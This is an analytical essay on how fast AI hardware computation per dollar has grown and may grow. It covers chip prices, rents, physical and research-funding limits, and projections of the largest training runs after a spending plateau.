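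An H100 with a maximum speed of 990 teraflop/s and a price of $30,000 provides 3.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. If it runs for four years at 40% utilisation, each dollar of its price buys

3.3 × 10¹⁰ × 0.4 × 1.26 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

not counting the cost of electricity, networking or a building.

Other measures of hardware progress, such as Moore's law and speed per chip, often stand in for price-performance, but they don't include price. Moore's law is about the number of transistors on a chip. Speed per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), but faster chips also cost more. Nvidia's leading chip sold for $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (the H100). The H100 performs 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100 at six times the price, so it must be about 100 times as fast. Using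 speed as a proxy for price-performance would therefore overestimate the gain sixfold.

Rahman found in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that energy efficiency, the amount of computation a chip performs per unit of electricity, has improved by 40% a year, doubling every two years. (Epoch's overview gives a doubling time of 2.7 years for the same 40%, which is inconsistent.) Price-performance has improved at roughly the same rate, so a dollar's worth of AI chips draws about as much power as it used to.

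### Number formats

Chips work faster on shorter numbers. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed, and AI chips also have special units for multiplying matrices that are much faster than their general-purpose circuits. A single chip therefore has several maximum speeds. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a forum post, puts the price of an H100 at $30,603. At that price, a dollar buys the following:

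| Type of operation on an H100 | Teraflop/s | FLOP/s per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose units | 67 | 2.2 × 10⁹ |
| Matrix units, 16-bit | 990 | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Matrix units, 8-bit | 1,979 | 6.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Matrix units, 8-bit, including skipped operations | 3,958 | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |

The last row applies to networks in which half the values are zero. The chip can skip multiplications by zero, but the advertised speed still counts them. The post lists this figure as the H100's 8-bit speed, although a commenter pointed out that it seemed to include the skipped operations. The highest figure is almost sixty times the lowest, which is as much as price-performance would improve in twelve years if it grew by a factor of 1.4 each year.

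A change of number format can thus look like years of hardware progress. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found, from limited data, that 16-bit matrix units were about ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Researchers who follow OpenAI's convention count every operation equally, whatever its precision, so by their measure this change alone made a dollar buy about ten times as much training compute. Spread over ten years, that adds a factor of 1.26 a year. Developers cannot repeat it many times, because they have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, and Epoch thinks there is little or no room to go lower.

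Epoch's newest price series avoids most of this problem by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits each operation uses, so two 8-bit operations count as much as one 16-bit operation.

### Chips, systems and rents

Epoch AI warns that its chip prices leave out the server, networking, cooling and building that a chip needs. One of its older series came closer to the full cost by dividing the price of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight.

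Chips are only part of the cost of a data centre. By August 2026, the Colossus 2 data centre had cost about $32,500 per H100-equivalent of capacity. If it holds mostly GB200 and GB300 chips, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the chips alone should have cost $11,000 to $15,000 per H100-equivalent on Epoch's figures, or between a third and a half of the total. Including the other costs has less effect on how fast computation per dollar grows than on how much computation a dollar buys. The cost of cooling and power equipment depends largely on how much electricity the chips draw, so if a dollar's worth of chips draws the same power as before, the whole system should get cheaper about as fast as the chips do.

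Profit margins also affect the price. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100. But Google designs that chip itself and pays only its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's gross margin. That margin is about 75%, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia customers face AI server price hikes of more than 15%*. If Nvidia sold at cost, its chips' performance per dollar would immediately quadruple, equal to about four years of improvement at 1.4 times a year.

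Developers who rent pay for all of this in one hourly rate, but advertised rates can be misleading because most rentals are private contracts of six months or longer, and posted prices tend to lag behind them, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). In mid-October 2026, an H100 cost $2.74 an hour on an index of transactions and $3.53 at the median advertised rate, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Amazon charged $6.88 an hour for an H100 without a commitment, according to IntuitionLabs. At 40% utilisation, a dollar bought 5.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP at the transaction price and 2.1 × 10¹⁷ at Amazon's.

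### From ENIAC to the H100

MIT FutureTech showed how far prices have fallen by calculating what a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, its rough figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus, would have cost in 1946 and 2012.

The 1946 machine is ENIAC, the first programmable, general-purpose electronic computer. It performed about 500 FLOP/s, so running continuously for nine years it would have completed 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP. An H100 at 40% utilisation does that in less than half a millisecond. The training run would have needed 700 trillion ENIACs running for those nine years. ENIAC cost $487,000 to build at the time. Including nine years of electricity, the total for one machine is about $12 million in today's money.

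MIT FutureTech based its calculation for 2012, the year of AlexNet, on Titan, then the world's largest supercomputer. Titan cost $97 million and lasted seven years, and the calculation assumes 25% utilisation. The modern run uses H100s at $1.50 an hour.

| Hardware | Speed in use | Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP (2026 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1946 | 500 FLOP/s | $9 × 10²¹ |
| Titan, 2012 | 6.75 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | $12 billion |
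| One rented H100, 2026 | 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | $105 million |

The cost of computation fell 719 billion-fold in the 66 years from ENIAC to Titan, and 114-fold in the 14 years from Titan to the H100. (The essay says 719 trillion-fold for the first period, but its own figures give 719 billion-fold.) MIT FutureTech concludes that the years since 2012 have brought "minimal efficiency gains", which is misleading because the second period is so much shorter. Price-performance grew 1.51-fold a year in the first period and 1.40-fold a year in the second, so the pace dropped only a little.

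The estimate of 1.40-fold a year depends on uncertain inputs. At October's transaction price of $2.74 an hour, the modern run costs $192 million, and the improvement since 2012 drops to 1.34-fold a year. Titan's speed is probably for 64-bit numbers, the usual standard for supercomputers, whereas the H100's is for 16-bit numbers. Adjusting for both the price and this difference lowers the estimate to 1.22-fold a year. On the other hand, the H100 is a 2022 design, and newer chips offer more computation per dollar. Its rent also includes the owner's profit and the cost of a building, which Titan's figure excludes.

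### The measured rates

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015, updated until 2022) compares several studies going back to the 1940s. The economist William Nordhaus found that computing power per dollar had grown 55% a year since 1940. Studies that measured millions of instructions per second (MIPS) found similar growth, while the best long-run data on floating-point operations showed slower growth. Nordhaus also found that growth was uneven, at less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and about 80% a year from 1980 to 2001. Extrapolating the earlier rate to the later period would have underestimated the gain by a factor of more than 600.

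Epoch's study of GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 found that price-performance at 32-bit precision doubled every 2.5 years, or faster for the GPUs that machine-learning researchers typically used. A later Epoch estimate put growth at about 30% a year (Rahman 2024, *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*). The latest revision, which also appears on Epoch's November 2026 dashboard, puts it at 49% a year.

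| Measurement | Period | Growth per year | Tenfold time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, standard operations | 1940–2001 | 1.55× | 5.3 years |
| AI Impacts, MIPS | since the 1940s | 1.58× | 5 years |
| AI Impacts, FLOP/s | since the 1940s | 1.35× | 7.7 years |
| AI Impacts, MIPS or FLOP/s | 1990–2015 | 1.78× | 4 years |
| AI Impacts, cheapest hardware | 2011–2017 | 1.15–1.26× | 10–16 years |
| Epoch AI, all GPUs | 2006–2021 | 1.32× | 8.3 years |
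| Epoch AI, GPUs typical of AI research | 2006–2021 | 1.40× | 6.9 years |
| Epoch AI, fastest GPUs | 2006–2021 | 1.26× | 9.8 years |
| Rahman, AI hardware | up to 2024 | 1.30× | 8.8 years |
| Epoch AI, AI chips weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 1.49× | 5.8 years |
| MIT FutureTech, ENIAC to Titan | 1946–2012 | 1.51× | 5.6 years |
| MIT FutureTech, Titan to H100 | 2012–2026 | 1.40× | 6.8 years |

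AI Impacts based its slow rate for 2011–2017 on theoretical 32-bit speeds and a general processor benchmark, so the rate would not have included any gains from 16-bit matrix units.

For its latest figure, Epoch AI divided the total performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, so chips that sold more count for more. The 90% confidence interval for annual growth is 36% to 66%. Almost all the growth came from one new generation of chips, Blackwell. Price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. Over the whole period, performance per dollar rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, a factor of 2.5 in 2.75 years, or 40% a year. Epoch's fitted trend is steeper because price-performance dipped just after the series began.

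### Which rate to extrapolate

Small differences between these rates matter a lot in a long forecast. Over twenty years, price-performance increases 38-fold if it grows by a factor of 1.2 a year, 190-fold at 1.3, about 840-fold at 1.4 and 3,300-fold at 1.5.

The forum post on super-exponential growth argues that all such rates are too low. It fits a curve to data going back to 1900, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking and had fallen to 0.93 years by 2023. On this view, each type of hardware improves quickly and then levels off, but another type replaces it, so studies that cover only GPUs miss the larger pattern. The curve implied a roughly thousandfold gain by 2030, compared with about tenfold on an ordinary exponential trend.

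Commenters objected that the author had no theoretical reason for choosing such a curve and that transistors cannot shrink below the size of atoms. One of them, a former chip designer, noted that successive hundredfold gains had taken six, nine and then eleven years, so progress was slowing. The curve's thousandfold gain in seven years should have meant about a tenfold gain by the end of 2025, but Epoch measured a 2.5-fold gain.

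Epoch's figure of 1.49 times a year is the best measurement of what AI developers have recently paid, but it covers only three years, too few to support a twenty-year forecast. Over a longer period, Epoch estimates that the GB300 of 2025 delivers 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 of 2016, which is also 1.49 times a year. However, the P100 had no matrix units. If 16-bit matrix units are ten times as fast as 32-bit arithmetic, and the switch to 16-bit numbers accounts for a factor of two, then the matrix units themselves account for a factor of about five. Without them, the gain would have been about sevenfold, or 1.25 times a year.

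So the choice of rate depends largely on whether future engineers will find improvements as large as the matrix unit. The full historical rate of 1.4 to 1.5 is reasonable if they will, and 1.2 to 1.3 if the easy gains are gone. Memory is another reason for caution. In Epoch's hardware study, memory capacity and access speed doubled only about every four years, or 1.19-fold a year, while computing speed doubled every 2.3 years. If memory keeps lagging, chips will wait for data more of the time and do less useful work than their maximum speed suggests.

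A reasonable central assumption is that computation per dollar grows by a factor of 1.4 per year, which is slightly above the long-run rate for floating-point operations and below the latest figure for AI chips. A factor of 1.2 is also plausible and would give less than a twentieth of the gain over twenty years, so a forecast that uses only 1.4 leaves out most of the uncertainty.

### The memory shortage of 2026

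Epoch's latest series ends in December 2025, just before memory became much more expensive. AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, and manufacturers shifted production from ordinary memory to meet that need. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers* (2026), contract prices for ordinary memory rose 90% to 95% in the first quarter of 2026, and analysts expected another 58% to 63% in the second. The two increases together would triple the price in six months. Prices for the stacked memory inside AI chips rose much less. Suppliers raised their 2026 prices for one common type by close to 20%.

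The price increases have begun to reach buyers of AI hardware. The Business Times carried a Bloomberg report that many Nvidia servers will cost over 15% more from early 2027. With computation per dollar growing 1.4 times a year, a rise of that size cancels about five months of progress.

Rents have gone up much more. A one-year contract for an H100 cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. Rents for newer chips rose fastest. From January to October 2026, rents rose 35% for the H100, 160% for the H200 and 120% for the B200, a Blackwell chip (Asianet Newsable, *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*). These prices fluctuate a lot. On the trading platform Ornn, the H100 went from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to 7 September (정 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). But list prices have risen too. In October, the cloud company Nebius raised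 its hourly rate from $3.85 to $4.50 for the H100 and from $7.85 to $9.50 for the newer B300 (Asianet Newsable 2026, *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*).

Computation became more expensive to rent in 2026, but memory prices explain only part of the increase, because adding 15% to the price of a server cannot by itself double the rent of its chips. SemiAnalysis attributes most of the increase to demand, particularly from AI agents, which use far more computation than chatbots. It thinks memory prices made the shortage worse indirectly. Server makers raised their prices by more than their own costs had risen, and some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new data centres.

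When rents double, renters lose about two years of progress if computation per dollar otherwise grows by a factor of 1.4 a year. Developers that own their chips or signed long contracts before 2026 have avoided most of the increase. Rents could also fall again if supply catches up with demand, so a projection that starts from late-2026 rents and applies a long-run growth rate may underestimate how much computation a dollar will buy later.

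## Whether hardware would keep improving if spending stopped growing

Forecasts of training compute after spending levels off usually assume that hardware keeps improving at its historical rate, so a developer with a flat budget still gets about 1.4 times as much computation each year. But chip companies pay for the research behind those improvements out of sales. If AI developers stopped increasing their spending on chips, research budgets would probably stop growing too, and hardware might improve more slowly. In the extreme version of this objection, improvement would nearly stop.

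### The research behind Moore's law

The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), measured how much research it took to sustain Moore's law from 1971 to 2014. They divided the total research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers by the wage of high-skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing by about 35% a year. By 2014, each researcher therefore contributed an eighteenth as much growth as in 1971, a decline of 6.8% a year.

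The decline is eightfold if each company's spending counts only in proportion to its semiconductor patents, 26-fold on a broader measure of research spending, and 347-fold for Intel alone. The blog Nintil points out that transistor counts are the most favourable measure, because others, such as computations per dollar, have slowed. Soft Machines' *Eroom's law strikes again* argues that research spending could not keep growing at this pace, and that this explains much of the recent slowdown in computing power.

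So hardware needs ever more research to keep improving at the same rate. How quickly would it slow down if research stopped growing? *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, has an equation for this:

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ

H is the amount of computation per dollar of hardware, and R is research spending. The constant θ sets the overall pace, φ describes how much harder progress becomes as hardware improves, and λ describes how much extra research helps. Bloom and colleagues mostly assume that λ is 1, so doubling research spending doubles the growth rate.

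Suppose research has grown at a rate e, just fast enough to keep hardware improving at a constant rate g. Once research stops growing, the equation implies that after t years the rate of improvement will be

g / (1 + e × t)

Growth of 1.4-fold a year is a continuous rate of 0.34, and Bloom and colleagues' main estimate of e is 0.068. After ten years of flat research, the rate falls to 0.34/1.68, or 0.20, which is growth of 1.22-fold a year. Their other measures give somewhat different results:

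| Whose research counts | Growth after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Total gain in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow measure (8-fold rise) | 1.31× | 1.26× | 1.19× | 112× |
| Main estimate (18-fold) | 1.29× | 1.22× | 1.15× | 70× |
| Broad measure (26-fold) | 1.28× | 1.21× | 1.14× | 60× |
| Intel only (347-fold) | 1.22× | 1.15× | 1.09× | 26× |

If hardware kept improving 1.4-fold a year, the total gain over twenty years would be about 840-fold. On the main estimate, flat research lowers the average improvement to 1.24-fold a year. The objection is therefore right that flat research would slow hardware progress, and the effect over twenty years is large, but the slowdown is gradual. If extra research helps less than proportionally, the slowdown is milder, because past hardware progress depended less on the growth of research.

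These figures assume that computation per dollar responds to research the way transistor counts have, and that the number of researchers stays constant. A research budget that grows as fast as GDP should keep that number constant, because wages rise with the economy. A budget that only keeps up with inflation would pay for slightly fewer researchers each year.

The rising price of chip factories could make the slowdown more abrupt. *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, an essay from the 1990s, says that the price of a factory doubled with every three-year generation, but transistors still got cheaper because manufacturers sold so many of them. If sales stayed flat and factory prices kept doubling, an industry that could afford eight factories of one generation could afford four of the next, then two, then one. After that, it would have to use each generation for longer.

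### Other sources of research money

Buyers of personal computers, phones and servers also pay for chip research. They funded nearly all of the 18-fold increase that Bloom and colleagues measured, which mostly happened before AI developers were important customers. These buyers will still want denser and more efficient transistors after AI spending levels off, but they have less need for the matrix units and stacked memory in AI chips, so progress in those parts would depend more on AI sales. Unless their purchases grow quickly, they will only keep research at its existing level, which is the case in the table above.

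Another reply is that gains from the spending boom will arrive late. Chip research takes years to reach products, so spending in the 2020s could still be improving chips in the 2030s. If research was 50% above its old trend when the boom ended and then stayed flat, GATE's equation would give a 245-fold gain over twenty years, or 1.32-fold a year. This is probably optimistic, because Bloom and colleagues note that a sudden increase in research can lead to duplicated work and less talented hires, so a rapid rise in spending is likely to achieve less than a gradual one.

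The trend has also continued past many predictions of its end. In the early 2000s, the chip industry's roadmap predicted that most of a processor's power would soon go to current leaking through idle transistors. This did not happen, partly because manufacturers adopted a new transistor shape that leaks far less (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*). According to a calculation in a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk, slow memory could limit the growth of training compute to threefold by 2030 if developers did not let the time spent moving data more than double. Training compute for the largest models grew more than twentyfold over roughly the next two years.

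This record is a good reason to doubt that any one technical obstacle will stop progress. It is weaker evidence that progress would continue after spending levels off, because engineers overcame the earlier obstacles while research budgets were growing. Part of the trend may also have ended already, since Asterisk reports estimates that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and has since risen. If so, later gains in computation per dollar have come mainly from chips that do more computation per transistor.

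### Savings that happen only once

Some price cuts would be one-time drops in the cost of computation. The most obvious is a fall in chip makers' profit margins, which might happen if demand stopped growing and competition increased.

As an upper limit, suppose a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips costs $49,000 per chip, of which the server accounts for about $34,000 and the rest goes on networking, land, buildings and power equipment. If 90% of the server's price were profit, removing all of it would cut the total by a little over 60%. A dollar would then buy about 2.6 times as much computation, and

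ln 2.6 / ln 1.4 ≈ 2.8 years

so developers would gain almost three years of normal progress, once.

The real saving would probably be smaller. If chips make up a third to a half of a data centre's cost, removing Nvidia's 75% margin would cut the total by 25% to 37%, worth only 0.9 to 1.4 years. Nvidia also pays for its research out of this margin, so competition that eliminated it would slow later progress. Some of the saving may also come before any plateau, since Google and Amazon already design their own chips.

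A gradual fall in margins could easily look like faster technical progress. If falling margins cut costs by 60% over ten years, computation per dollar would grow 1.53-fold a year during that time, then return to growing 1.4-fold a year. A forecaster who extrapolated the higher rate for another decade would overestimate computation per dollar by a factor of 2.5.

Shorter number formats are another one-time saving. Going from 8 bits to 4 is worth about two years of progress. Two further halvings would be worth about four years but would leave each number with one bit, which allows only two values. Long before that, training would probably need so many extra operations that the shorter format no longer saved anything.

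### How small transistors can get

In *Predicting GPU Performance* (Epoch AI, 2022), Hobbhahn and Besiroglu estimated when GPUs would stop getting faster. They found that transistor size and the number of cores (units that calculate in parallel) explained almost all the growth in speed among 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. They then extended both trends to their likely limits. Transistors cannot shrink below about 0.7 nanometres, roughly the size of a silicon atom. Each core also needs a minimum number of transistors, and no core in their data had fewer than 600,000.

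Their median dates for reaching the two limits were 2030 and 2033. They expected progress to end between 2027 and 2035, with GPUs performing 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, not counting matrix units. The H100 already performs 6.7 × 10¹³, so GPUs would become only 1.5 to 15 times faster.

Epoch also gives the limit as 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, but this seems to be a mistake. That is roughly the total computation a whole GPU performs in three years at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At a price of $30,000 per GPU, the limit would be between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. In a forum discussion of *Predicting GPU performance*, the researchers said they had wanted to forecast computation per dollar but found prices too hard to predict.

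The estimate leaves out several ways to keep improving hardware, such as stacking transistors in layers or building cores from fewer transistors. It also assumes transistors keep shrinking as fast as they did in the previous fifteen years. If they shrink more slowly, the limit comes later, but each year until then brings a smaller gain.

Manufacturers also have more room to increase transistor density than the names of their processes suggest. In a "3-nanometre" process, neighbouring transistor gates are about 48 nanometres apart, according to Ho and colleagues. Epoch quotes a 2021 estimate that manufacturers could fit 20 to 100 times as many transistors into the same area, depending on whether they can stack them. If computation per dollar rose in proportion, it could grow 1.4-fold a year for 9 to 14 years. But stacking may reduce costs much less than that, because manufacturers still have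 to pay for every layer.

### Energy per operation

Even a free chip would need electricity, so energy efficiency sets a limit on how cheap computation can get. Ho and colleagues estimated that limit for CMOS, the technology behind nearly all current processors.

Ho and colleagues started with Landauer's principle, a law of physics under which erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. A transistor needs 10 to 100 times as much energy to store a bit reliably. They assumed that one operation on 4-bit numbers requires 30 to 3,000 transistor switches. They then added the energy needed to charge the wires between transistors, which depends on the length of the wires and the square of the voltage.

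Their central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule at 4 bits. They assumed that the energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, so the limit at 16 bits is a sixteenth of that, or 2.9 × 10¹⁴. The H100 achieves about 1.4 × 10¹², so efficiency could improve about 200-fold. This estimate is very uncertain. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of about 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

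Electricity is still a small part of the cost of computation. Ho and colleagues calculate that the electricity to run an H100 for five years costs about $3,000, compared with $30,000 for the chip. If chips became free but no more efficient, computation would get only 11 times cheaper. If they also became 200 times as efficient, it would get about 2,200 times cheaper, and any further drop would require cheaper electricity.

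If the price of computation fell 1.4-fold a year from the H100's release in 2022, it would reach that floor around 2045. A fivefold error in either direction would move the date to about 2040 or 2050. Progress would probably slow before then, because chips will never be free. In GATE, the rate of improvement is proportional to the number of factors of ten that remain before the ceiling. With a ceiling of 2,200-fold, the rate would halve after a gain of about 47-fold.

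Developers could go beyond this limit with different hardware. Ho and colleagues exclude reversible circuits, which recover most of the energy from each operation, and chips that compute with light or continuous electrical signals.

### Recent chips and roadmaps

Transistor density has grown slowly in recent years. According to the forum post *The pace of progress 4 years later*, the densest chips on sale by late 2025 had only about 35% more transistors per unit area than Apple's M1 chip of 2020. That is roughly 6% a year, compared with 41% if density doubled every two years. The 6% figure somewhat understates the trend, because the M1 was unusually dense for its time and the next generation of chips was about to come out.

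The industry's official roadmap has also slipped. In 2021, it projected that manufacturers would reach a half-pitch (half the distance between neighbouring lines on a chip) of 8 nanometres in 2028. It now projects 2033. The roadmap attributes the delay to other improvements that have made shrinking less urgent, such as routing power through the back of the chip, which frees space on the front. It is hard to tell whether manufacturers chose these improvements because they were cheaper or because shrinking had become too difficult.

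Nvidia's Rubin chips have about 1.4 times as many transistors in the same area as their predecessor, Blackwell, but Nvidia advertised a 3.3-fold increase in 8-bit speed. Much of the difference must come from higher clock speeds and from giving more of the chip to short number formats, and designers can't keep doing either indefinitely.

Memory is improving even more slowly. Static memory, the fast kind on the processor, has almost stopped shrinking, and the newest processes from TSMC and Intel increase its density by less than 20%. The density of ordinary memory grows about 7% a year, doubling about once a decade, and its access speed also lags behind processor speed.

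Chip designers have found ways to work around slow memory. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* describes an Nvidia design that runs the memory-heavy part of a job on one set of GPUs and the calculation-heavy part on another. This improves utilisation without making the chips faster, so a system that runs at 40% utilisation can gain at most a factor of 2.5. Groq and Cerebras rely on static memory next to the processing units. This memory is fast, but its density is hardly improving. Manufacturers may soon be able to build ordinary memory in many layers, which could raise its density much faster.

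### AI-designed chips and new technologies

AI might speed up chip research. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describes a feedback loop in which better AI automates more research, hardware improves faster, and cheaper computation leads to better AI.

According to GATE's equation, research has to grow by about 6.8% a year, or nearly fourfold in twenty years, for hardware to keep improving 1.4-fold a year. If budgets are flat, AI would have to make each dollar of research almost four times as productive over that time. This seems possible for chip design, which is mostly done on computers, but it is harder in manufacturing, where engineers have to build equipment and test physical processes.

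A plateau also makes it less likely that AI will multiply the output of chip researchers. If AI could do that, it could probably do the same in other industries, and investors would have a good reason to keep increasing their spending. A long plateau is most likely if AI is useful but doesn't transform research. Even modest help from AI would still offset part of the slowdown in hardware progress.

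New technologies could bring larger gains but are hard to predict. In 2023, Asterisk estimated that three-dimensional designs could increase transistor density at least tenfold by 2030, that specialised chips could be up to ten times as fast, and that replacing transistors might bring a 5-fold to 1,000-fold gain. Optical switches, for example, can be far faster than transistors, but they have to be much larger because the channels that carry light can't be much narrower than its wavelength.

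Few such ideas reach mass production. *The pace of progress 4 years later* reports that several new kinds of memory that seemed promising in 2021 have "gone quiet". Its author had thought that having ten possible solutions to a problem made success likely, and now thinks this was too optimistic. New technologies might keep hardware improving at the historical rate, but a forecast shouldn't depend on them.

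### A range for the years after a plateau

The most important question for a long forecast is how much research continues. Applying GATE's equation with Bloom and colleagues' main estimate to four cases gives the following:

| Research after the plateau | Average growth over 20 years | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing as before | 1.40× a year | 840× |
| Flat, at 50% above its old trend | 1.32× a year | 245× |
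| Flat, at its old trend | 1.24× a year | 70× |
| Falls by half, then flat | 1.14× a year | 13× |

The first case is possible only if other chip buyers or AI tools make up for flat AI spending. It would also run into the energy limit. If spending levels off in 2028, another twenty years of improvement at 1.4-fold a year would make computation about 6,300 times cheaper than on the H100 of 2022, well beyond the limit's central estimate of 2,200. The last case requires either a crash or AI purchases that fund most of the chip industry's research and then fall sharply.

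Computation per dollar could therefore reasonably be expected to grow by a factor of 1.15 to 1.4 a year in the twenty years after a plateau, with 1.25 as a central estimate. The rate would probably be closer to 1.4 in the first few years, while earlier research was still reaching products, and closer to 1.15 by the end. At 1.25, computation per dollar grows tenfold in about ten years, compared with about seven years at the historical rate and more than sixteen at the bottom of the range.

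## Projections of the largest training run after the plateau

Three published projections follow the largest training run through a slowdown and on to 2050 or later. In Vladimir Nesov's 2025 projection, spending abruptly stops growing in 2028. In Ajeya Cotra's 2020 projection, spending grows until a single run costs 1% of US GDP. Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla assumed in 2022 that fast growth would fade over several decades. The projections for 2050 range from about 10³² to more than 10³⁵ FLOP, mostly because of different assumptions about spending, some of which are unstated.

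### A sharp stop in 2028

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) starts from training systems that developers had built or were building, and extends the pattern to 2028.

| Year | Chips | Speed of system (FLOP/s) | Price of system | Training run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 | 1 × 10²⁰ | $4–5bn | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28bn | 4 × 10²⁷ |
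| 2028 | projected | 1.5 × 10²² | $140bn | 5 × 10²⁸ |

The 2022 system trained GPT-4, and the 2026 one is OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. For the later systems, Nesov assumes 40% utilisation and three and a half months of training. For Abilene this gives

1.1 × 10²¹ × 0.4 × 9.2 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

From 2022 to 2026, the speed of the largest system rises about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year. Its price rises 2.35-fold a year from 2024 to 2026. At that pace, the price would reach $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought no company would pay unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. In his projection, spending therefore stops growing after the 2028 system, and compute then grows only as fast as hardware gets cheaper, which he put at 1.4-fold a year.

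The systems of 2028 are about 2,000 times as fast as those of 2022. Repeating that increase at the slower rate takes

ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years,

so growth that took six years before the plateau takes until about 2050 after it. The largest run of that year would use roughly 10³² FLOP.

Eighteen months of evidence mostly supports the first half of this projection. By August 2026, the Colossus 2 data centre was about as fast as Nesov expected Abilene to be. In December 2025, Lee expected that by the end of 2027 Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would be able to do more than 225 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month. At that rate, the site would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three and a half months, slightly more than Nesov's growth rate gives for 2027. Capacity would still have to triple during 2028 to reach Nesov's figure for that year.

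Computing power has cost more than Nesov assumed. His figures for Abilene come to about $22,000 per H100-equivalent, including buildings and networking. Colossus 2 cost $32,500 per H100-equivalent, and Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle data centre cost $50,000, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $35 billion for 700,000 H100-equivalents. If the 2028 system is more expensive than he assumed by the same proportion, $140 billion will buy between two fifths and two thirds of the computing power he expected, and every later date in his projection will move back by one to two and a half years. On the other hand, $140 billion looks less extreme than it did in 2025, since SpaceX alone plans to invest twice that in 2027.

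A larger discrepancy is that developers have not used whole systems for single runs. Training GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, about a quarter of what Nesov's 2026 system could deliver in one run. If the largest run of 2028 also used a quarter of what the largest system could deliver, it would take about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Compute growing 3.55-fold a year makes up a fourfold shortfall in about thirteen months, but at 1.4-fold a year this takes four years. Developers could also close the gap at any time by giving one run more of the chips they already own, so it is less of an obstacle than a shortage of money would be.

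Developers may have little reason to train on this scale if they run out of text. Nesov calculates that a model which uses only a small fraction of its parameters (its adjustable numbers) at a time might train best on about 240 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would then need 1,400 trillion tokens. The datasets that developers disclosed in 2025 held 36 to 40 trillion. Repeating a dataset about five times works nearly as well as using new text, and further repetition still helps somewhat, up to about fifteen times, so 100 trillion tokens repeated fourteen times might be just enough. By the same formula, a run of 10³² FLOP would need more than 60,000 trillion tokens. Nesov expects developers to use much of the compute for other things, such as training on video, and he expects the second 2,000-fold increase to improve models less than the first did.

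### More chips or more money

A commenter on Nesov's post proposed calculating the same quantity from the supply of chips instead of from spending:

training compute = speed per unit of chip area × chip area produced × share of chips used in the run × duration

For the late 2020s, the commenter expected yearly growth factors of 1.35 for speed per area, 1.65 for production and 1.5 for the share of chips in one run. These multiply to about 3.3, close to Nesov's 3.55. The two approaches differ more after the plateau. The share stops growing because a run can't use more than all the chips. Production slows once AI has taken up the spare capacity at the most advanced chip factories, because further growth requires new factories. The commenter's best guesses for the long run were 1.3 for production and 1.2 for speed per area, which combine to about 1.56-fold growth a year. If production grew 1.2-fold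 a year, Nesov's 1.4 would require speed per area to improve only 1.16-fold, which the commenter thought too pessimistic.

Nesov replied that chip production doesn't limit the size of a single system if its owner is short of money. He also doubted that a given area of chip would get cheaper, because chips are becoming more complicated to make. But he accepted that spending might keep growing slowly, and used the dot-com boom to estimate how much. The boom's largest projects cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars. Twenty-five years later, the largest technology companies could afford about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. If AI companies follow the same pattern, the largest will be able to invest $420 billion a year by 2050, three times the price of the 2028 system. Nesov then assumed that one system could use two years of that investment, or $840 billion.

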